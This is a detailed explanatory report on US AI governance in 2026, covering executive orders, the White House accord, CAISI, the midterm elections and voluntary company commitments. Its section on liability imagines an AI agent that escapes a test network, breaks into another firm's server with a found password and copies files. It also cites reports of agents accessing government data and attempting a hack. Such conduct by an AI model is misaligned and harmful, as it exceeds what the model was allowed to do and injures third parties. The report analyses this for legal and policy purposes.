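# United States AI policy in 2026: light federal regulation and voluntary company commitments

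## What the federal government has done about AI, and by what means

The US federal government governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through presidential orders and agreements with companies. Congress has not passed a law imposing safety duties on developers of the most capable AI systems. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make those developers report to the government on their models. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. He has since relied on instructions to federal agencies, voluntary testing and, from 29 September 2026, an accord in which the leaders of six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors.

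Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Frontier AI models raise questions that ordinary software does not, because nobody specifies their abilities in advance. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but they train a frontier model. They run enormous quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure alters the weights until the network performs well. The developer then has to test the model to find out what it can do, and tests can miss things. The same model may draft a letter, find a flaw in a hospital's network and explain a laboratory procedure, and anyone who steals a copy of the weights gets all of those abilities.

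Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), legally defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, its weights) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against these uses. The accord of September 2026 covers much the same dangers, and the two administrations differ far more over how to deal with them than over what they are. According to the law firm Arnold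 & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the accord's signatories are to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

### The instruments and their reach

A statute has the widest reach because it can bind anyone under American jurisdiction. Congress could require every frontier developer to test its models or report its accidents, and set fines for those that refuse. Both houses pass a statute and the president signs it, or two thirds of each house override his veto. Only another statute can undo it, unless a court finds it unconstitutional.

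Agencies can also write rules with the force of law, but only on matters that a statute assigns to them. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final choice, and it must follow a similar procedure to withdraw the rule later. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute, and Congress can cancel one by legislation. No statute gives any agency general authority over frontier models, so agencies have had little basis for writing rules about them.

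Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* defines executive orders as directives that the president writes to officials within the executive branch. They bind those officials but are not laws, although news reports often describe them that way. An order reaches a private company only where Congress has already given the president or an agency some power over that company, and the order directs officials to use it. A president can revoke any executive order, including a predecessor's, with a signature. In June 2026, after Trump had signed an order that bars mandatory government clearance of AI models, the law firm Linklaters reminded its clients that the bar is legally effective but that a president can revise or repeal it very easily. A permissive order therefore gives developers no more lasting protection than Biden's stricter order gave the public.

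The federal government is also a large customer and can write conditions into its contracts. These conditions bind only companies that want the business, and they last only as long as the contract terms and the purchasing policy behind them. They can still reach other companies, because a vendor that accepts a condition may have to impose it on its suppliers. Purchasing power can also give companies a reason to join a nominally voluntary scheme. Linklaters expected developers who give the government early access to their models to be better placed for federal contracts.

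A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes about its conduct that no statute requires. It covers only the companies that made it, carries no penalty of its own, and ends when the company withdraws it or stops keeping it. Breaking the promise may still have consequences under other laws. Arnold & Porter mentions suits over unfair or deceptive practices, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, if a listed company misleads investors by breaking its promise. The firm also expects such promises to influence what courts and insurers consider reasonable care, even for companies that made none.

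### The main events since 2023

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives a chronology of the administration's actions on AI. It begins with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", followed by the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for removing regulations the administration considered onerous. Trump has signed several executive orders on AI since then, two of which bear most directly on AI regulation. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, targets state AI laws. The other, from June 2026, deals mostly with computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the June order to members of Congress, describes it as treating AI as both a strategic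 asset and a new route of attack.

| Date | Event | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | The Biden White House obtains eight promises from 16 companies (the 2023 commitments) | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models | Executive order resting on a statute |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes order 14110 | Executive order |
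| July 2025 | Trump releases the AI Action Plan | Policy plan for federal agencies |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs order 14365, directed at state AI laws | Executive order |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs order 14409, with a voluntary scheme for early government access to models | Executive order |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
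| 4 October 2026 | Trump names the head of a new Super Intelligence Force | Presidential appointment |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections | Election |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the accord's signatories agree on first deadlines | Voluntary commitment |

There is no statute in the table, and Biden's order is the only entry that placed a legal duty on a developer.

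The accord's first deadlines appear in a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. According to the statement, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is softer, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These are still promises, and the White House named no consequence for missing a deadline, but they are specific enough that an outsider could check at least whether a company has hired an auditor.

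### What Biden's order required, and what ended with it

Section 4.2 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, the protections around those runs, who owned and held the model weights, and how the weights were guarded against theft. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

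The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for red-team testing. Until it did, a company had to give the government the results of any red-team testing it had already done on subjects including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and the possibility of a model copying itself and spreading.

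The order determined which models were covered by the amount of computation used to train them. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast links between machines in one data center. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

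Computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only an indirect measure of danger, and the order told the commerce secretary to update the criteria regularly.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for the national defense, including the power to require information from companies. That power allowed an order addressed to a cabinet secretary to impose a duty on private firms. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. Under that act, the commerce secretary was to propose rules requiring American cloud-computing providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

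The reporting provisions gave the government information about models but no authority over them. They set no minimum score for a model and gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a release. Linklaters summarizes the order as having imposed testing and reporting requirements, which is fair shorthand but leaves out these limits.

Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed another that gave his advisers 180 days to submit an AI action plan, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. This led to the plan of July 2025. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report, which had rested on the president's instruction to use the Defense Production Act. It did not affect the Act itself, so a later president could give the same instruction again as long as Congress keeps such powers in force. The 2023 commitments did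 not depend on the order, so revoking it did not release any company from them.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's administration had also launched a US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Trump's administration kept the office, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety." CAISI now tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

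Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to rename CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized the body under either name. No statute sets its tasks, and another secretary could narrow or close it. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The center's guidelines and standards would still be voluntary under the draft.

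### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the older term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do. The newspaper gives a more political reason, to improve the public's view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

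The order's new term "superintelligence" refers to whatever meets the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This usage could cause confusion because researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations or contracts. Arnold & Porter found no penalties in the order and no obligations on private parties.

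Trump has talked as if there were a mandate. On 8 October he posted that the White House regards people who use the old term as "THE ENEMY". In late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, he claimed that SEC chair Paul Atkins would soon make the new term mandatory, without explaining for whom or how.

The order's vocabulary could matter less than its instruction to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. He was to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, and to list the changes that other statutes would then need. Several laws rely on the present definition, so a narrower or broader one could change which products they cover. Another law firm, Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as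 "Super Intelligence"* (2026), foresees problems even without a new definition if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international technical standards.

The 60 days ran out on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a draft. The order does not say that the proposal will become public, and IBTimes UK's account of Trump's remarks that month does not mention one. A draft would not change the statutory definition, which only Congress can alter.

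### The midterm elections and the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. In the elections of 3 November 2026 they won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, as Lee (2026) reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Two races, both in Louisiana, remained open on 4 December. In the Senate, Democrats took nine seats from the Republicans and will hold a majority of 56 to 44, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. CBS News's *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* also reports 56 Senate seats and Democratic control of both chambers. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when the House is due to choose its speaker, most likely Hakeem Jeffries of New York. The old Congress, with its Republican-led House, sits until then.

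AI played some part in the election result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It adds that it is still unclear what any legislation would look like. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

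Congress will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to pass laws. A committee can call executives to testify and subpoena company documents without the president's agreement, and incoming chairs have already promised to look into AI companies. A statute needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted for it, a safety bill that Trump opposed would need roughly 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

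## The case for light federal regulation

Trump and his advisers have argued in four documents that the federal government should remove obstacles for AI developers, work with them on security, and use existing law against anyone who does harm. They say the government should not place safety duties on developers in advance.

Trump signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) three days after returning to office. The order made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It required Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sent to Congress in March,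 is a list of legislative recommendations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the earlier documents had set out strategy, while this one asked Congress to legislate. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, order 14409 of June 2026, Trump says America leads because of the industry's talent and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

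### Who holds the view

Vice President JD Vance made the case for light regulation to foreign governments at a summit in Paris in February 2025. When Trump signed the accord in September 2026, Vance again favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction to the Action Plan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new Super Intelligence Force. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who directs the Office of Personnel Management, co-chairs it and has become one of its main public advocates. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

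David Sacks, who also signed the plan's introduction, left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March 2026 but still argues the case in public. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the break with what it called Biden's "fear-based" approach in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. In *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong* (2026), Edward Longe, who directs technology policy at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, called the March recommendations Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI "rather than perform concern about it".

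### The argument, premise by premise

The case comes down to four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains lasting economic and military advantages.
2. Rules written in advance slow development and favor large established companies.
3. The technology changes faster than rules can.
4. Existing law already punishes actual harm.

From these the administration concludes that the federal government should not impose safety duties on developers before harm occurs.

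The plan's signatories wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They want allies to build on American chips, models and applications. A foreign hospital or ministry that has built its systems on American models has reason to keep buying them, so an early lead could last. The signatories compare the contest to the space race, but the comparison is imperfect because the United States won that race by reaching the moon, and nobody has defined what would count as winning in AI. If rivals can catch up within months, the leader has to keep advancing, so slow rules would hold it back year after year, but any single delay would be less decisive.

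A company that must test its models, document them and wait for an official's answer releases them later than one that doesn't have to. Much of the cost of compliance is also the same for a firm of 50 people as for one of 50,000, so it weighs more on newcomers. Vance made this point in Paris when he warned that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is a good argument against broad rules, but it is weaker against rules with a high threshold, such as Biden's reporting duty, which applied mainly to training runs too large for small firms to afford. The administration objected mainly to where Biden's order would lead. The Action Plan says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

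A rule aimed at large firms could still affect small ones. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public, so a rule that held it responsible for every later use might deter it from publishing them. The plan leaves the decision whether to publish "fundamentally up to the developer".

Kupor's argument concerns how fast AI changes. In an interview with Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, he said that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it, with unintended consequences. For example, a computation threshold could become outdated because developers may learn to get the same abilities out of less training. But Kupor's objection is to fixed rules, and Congress could instead require developers to take reasonable care or let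 an agency revise the technical details each year. Giving an agency that much discretion has its own danger, which Sacks addresses in a separate argument.

Sacks expects Democrats to create a federal AI department whose approval every frontier model would need. He expects its officials to withhold approval until developers address their concerns, which he thinks would include "disinformation" and dissent. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a sympathetic account of his remarks, notes that Michigan's Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for an agency with power to block releases and order shutdowns. Sacks's argument counts against giving officials open-ended power over releases. It is much weaker against requiring developers to report accidents or guard model weights from theft, because neither requirement would let officials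 influence what a model tells its users.

The premises about leadership and slowness together show that regulation has drawbacks, but not that these outweigh the harm it would prevent. The administration accepts that there are risks to address. Its plan calls for agencies to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a research database's copy of the text, includes an admission that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The plan's remedies are research and better testing. The case for light regulation therefore needs the premise about existing law, or some other reason to think that harm will be addressed. It does not need the premise about speed, which is mainly a reply to people who want to write better rules. How large the drawbacks of regulation are, and how far the United States leads China, are empirical questions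 with their own literature.

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Because that wording limits the argument to AI's early stage, someone could accept the argument and still favor rules later.

### When an AI agent breaks in and nobody meant it to

In March, the administration asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He listed the statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, along with any other federal criminal law that applies.

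Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) inside a closed network. The agent finds a way out, enters another firm's server with a password it came across, and copies files that help it finish its task. No employee asked for this, and nobody at the developer knows until the other firm calls. Recent reporting makes this scenario plausible. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) mentions unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models, and Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

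The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Its most general offense covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information. Congress substituted "intentionally" for "knowingly" in 1986 so that the offense would not cover people who enter a system by mistake. Another clause covers reckless damage, which seems closer to the example, but the intruder must still have entered on purpose. The fraud statutes on Trump's list are no easier to use, since identity fraud requires knowing conduct and wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud.

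A prosecutor therefore has to find someone who intended the break-in. The agent cannot be charged, because federal criminal law applies to people and organizations, and a program is neither. The developer is an organization, but its intent has to come from its employees. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have attributed to a company what its employees do and intend in the course of their work. No employee intended this intrusion, so a court could not attribute that intent to the developer.

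The prosecutor could ask a court to treat the agent as an employee and its planning as the company's intent. That would be a large step, and courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Willful blindness is a better-established route. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), people who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it count as knowing it. This might apply to a company that switched off its logs because it suspected what its agents were doing. If a company knew its agents sometimes escaped and ran them anyway, that would probably be recklessness, which the Supreme Court kept separate from willful blindness, and the Act does not punish reckless entry.

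But if engineers see the agent in the other firm's server and let it carry on, the continued access starts to look intentional. A customer who tells an agent to break in is committing ordinary hacking with a new tool. Trump's order addresses that kind of customer, referring to anyone who "utilizes AI" to get illegally into a computer, or who employs agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the order the same way in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Prosecutors may bring more such cases because of the order, but a president cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute. Existing criminal law on computer intrusion therefore covers misuse well but deals badly with accidents involving autonomous agents.

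Defenders reply that carelessness is a matter for the civil courts, since prison is for people who mean harm. The firm whose server the agent entered could sue the developer for negligence, which requires proof of a lack of reasonable care but not of intent. The standard of reasonable care also changes with the technology, which answers Kupor's worry about static rules. The March recommendations would leave states free to enforce their general laws against AI developers. Business customers and cloud providers can also insist on security terms in their contracts and sue if the developer breaks them, often without having to prove carelessness.

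This reply is serious but leaves gaps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue only over a violation of the Act, so they must again prove intent, and it expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim must show what a careful developer would have done with a technology that its own makers only partly understand, and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Many state courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is often what a break-in causes. A contract does not help a victim who never signed it. Courts award damages after the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is the weakest deterrent for the catastrophes that worry people most.

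The administration would also narrow liability in some areas. Its March recommendations to Congress would stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, and the chapter on protecting children warns against "open-ended liability." The Action Plan called for a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations to check whether their theories of liability burdened AI innovation. These proposals would not protect the developer in the example, because it was running its own agent. They could matter if a criminal customer had been running the agent and the developer had ignored the warning signs.

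Kupor and other officials also present securities law as a safeguard. According to Curi, they believe that outside audits and reports to company boards carry legal consequences that rival traditional government oversight. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so it gives the firm with the compromised server no claim unless that firm holds the developer's shares.

None of this proves that the government should license models, because Congress could fill the gap with a much smaller measure, such as making developers liable for break-ins by their agents even when no one was careless. That would be compatible with most of the administration's argument, but it would require a new law.

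### Where the administration is not hands-off

Trump intervenes in AI in several other ways, mostly by means other than safety rules.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The models that federal agencies buy must put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first, ExecutiveGov reported. Contracts under the order are to make a vendor that breaks these terms pay to remove its model. The administration can say that it is only choosing what to buy, but officials still have to judge whether a model's answers are neutral. The administration's own March recommendations ask Congress to stop the government from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons.

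The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* includes plans to strengthen enforcement of export controls on computing hardware, close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and sell American AI to allies. Both parties in Congress have criticized how the administration polices chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues describe a push for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill.

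The government has also cut off access to finished models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaims mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out, after what the company describes as about 90 minutes' warning. For a developer, this was harsher than anything in Biden's reporting rules.

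*Energy and data centers.* The Action Plan promises a larger electricity grid and faster permits for data centers and chip factories. In March the White House asked Congress to make it easier for developers to build their own power plants, and to make sure new data centers do not raise household electricity bills.

### Dissent among Republicans

The administration is divided. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews that the Commerce Department manages. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. Clayton has to bring the two camps together. The Force has 120 days to do its work, and Kupor has suggested that it may divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

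Several Republicans in Congress have gone further than either camp. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, filed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring developers to adopt a risk framework for their most advanced models, and cites a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte of California as an example. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft in March that broadly follows the White House. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, her draft differs on copyright and developers' liability, and would repeal Section 230, which shields online services from suits over what their users post.

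Cruz is the most surprising name. Before the election, he and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Companies could have challenged a blocking order in federal court. Republicans stood to gain from the override, since displacing state laws is one of the White House's aims. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

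These dissenters are far too few to help Democrats override a veto. However, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz rejects the idea of a separate AI committee but hopes the two parties can find common ground in the next Congress on "addressing catastrophic risk".

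## The case for voluntary commitments, and what the companies have promised

The Trump administration opposes safety rules written in advance, which leaves someone else to deal with a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this is the developers' job. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he said in an October interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The leading American developers have accepted that responsibility on paper, in eight commitments to the Biden White House, in promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and in the accord of September 2026.

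### The argument for promises

Legal scholars call such promises soft law, a term that also covers codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance. Soft law sets expectations for a company's behavior, but a government cannot enforce it directly. Not all of its academic supporters oppose regulation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long argued that legislation falls behind new technologies because they develop faster than legislatures act. He calls this the pacing problem and sees soft law as a way to provide some governance until legislation catches up.

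Companies and officials can agree on a promise quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about what became the accord at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he pitched the idea at that dinner, held for China's president Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text himself. The 2023 commitments took longer, but were first announced on 21 July, only eleven weeks after Biden officials met with four AI companies on 4 May. By contrast, senators negotiating a duty of care for AI companies had reached a standstill by the day of the accord. The accord was easier to agree on partly because it required less of companies than the Senate draft, which would have let the government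 block a model.

Soft law is also easier to revise, and supporters often cite genetic engineering as an example. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared. If Congress had written the original precautions into law, it would have had to vote again to loosen them. But the NIH paid for much of this research and could withdraw money from laboratories that ignored the guidelines. The federal government does not fund the training of frontier models in the same way. The NIH also changed its guidelines for every laboratory it funded, whereas an AI company can change its own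 policy alone, and can weaken it as well as improve it.

One argument for voluntary commitments is that developers know things about their models that officials don't. They employ many of the people who can test a frontier model, and they can examine it months before anyone outside sees it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Jay Clayton, a former SEC chair, has compared AI with finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC developed risk models with the industry.

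Clayton's comparison supports cooperation, but the banks were cooperating with regulators that could already penalize them. In a less encouraging example from finance, the SEC adopted rules in 2004 under which it supervised the parent companies of five large investment banks that had volunteered, and let the banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program in September 2008, days after Lehman Brothers, one of the five, went bankrupt, and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". That was too sweeping, since banks under compulsory supervision failed in the same crisis. Still, the investment banks had some of the best risk modelers in the world, and their estimates of their own risks were unreliable.

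Finally, promises can serve as drafts for law. Companies try out a practice, officials see which parts work, and legislators then require the useful parts of everyone. Biden's officials presented the 2023 commitments this way. In the fact sheet for the second round, copied on Longterm Wiki, they described working with companies on immediate steps while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Biden's order of October 2023 then required developers to report on red-team tests and the protection of model weights, which companies had also addressed in their promises that July. The White House was already preparing the order when it announced those promises, so they may not have caused it.

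Voluntary commitments are less likely to become law under Trump. The accord's signatories said it might later "make sense to codify these steps" in law, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as leaving room for tougher federal rules. But Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders had asked for it in the weeks before, according to El Cronista. Supporters of the accord also disagree about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

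### The company as judge of its own promise

A company that makes a voluntary commitment usually decides what the commitment means and whether it has kept it. Suppose a developer has promised "robust" testing, its safety team wants another month to investigate an odd result, and a rival is about to release a competing model. The executives must decide whether the tests so far count as robust, and they will lose customers if they decide the tests don't. Even honest executives could convince themselves that the testing was sufficient.

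*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes a post in which Zuckerberg defended the accord. He said the signatories' controls, audits and reviews should make people more confident that each lab's models will "work as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* argues more generally that developers have been the main assessors of their own models, and that an outside evaluator adds scrutiny that does not come from the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a commercial reason to expect good conduct when he said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". A hospital or bank will hesitate to buy a model that has broken into someone else's network.

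Self-assessment is also common under binding law. American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve each model before it goes on sale. These certificates are useful because the standards are public and specific, and because the regulator buys cars, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. Whether the reply works for AI therefore depends on how precisely the companies have worded their promises, and on who can check whether they have kept them.

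### The eight commitments of 2023

The companies that signed up with the Biden White House promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company test models for misuse, harm to society and national security dangers (red-teaming);
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from outside thieves and disloyal employees;
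4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example with prizes;
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable;
7. give priority to research on harm to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

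Seven companies made these promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. Apple joined in July 2024 and brought the total to 16.

The promises vary greatly in precision. In red-teaming, the companies agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, what a model can do with other software, and whether it can copy itself. They agreed to use independent experts in red-teaming every major release of a new model within the commitments' scope. They also agreed to publish a report with each significant release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can check whether such a report exists and covers those subjects. The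 promise to work on society's greatest challenges is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it.

The companies promised to look for dangers, guard the model weights and tell the public something about the results, but none of the eight commitments requires them to hold back a model that does badly in a test. The companies alone decide whether to release it.

The promises about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the best available in mid-2023, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The limit was sensible then because it spared companies from retesting products already on sale, and it still works because the leading models of 2026 are all far more powerful. Much of the text had little immediate application to some companies that joined in later rounds, such as Palantir and Salesforce, because they were not developing models at that level.

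The companies also said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has passed no such regulations for frontier models, so on a natural reading the commitments still stand. The wording leaves some room for dispute, because it describes an intention and does not specify whose regulations count. A company that wanted to drop its commitments could claim that European or state law already meets the condition.

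### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with foreign firms such as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia. All six companies behind the 2026 accord had already made the Seoul commitments.

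Each company at Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A developer uses a safety framework to explain which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. For example, a developer might withhold a model until it adds safeguards if tests show that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

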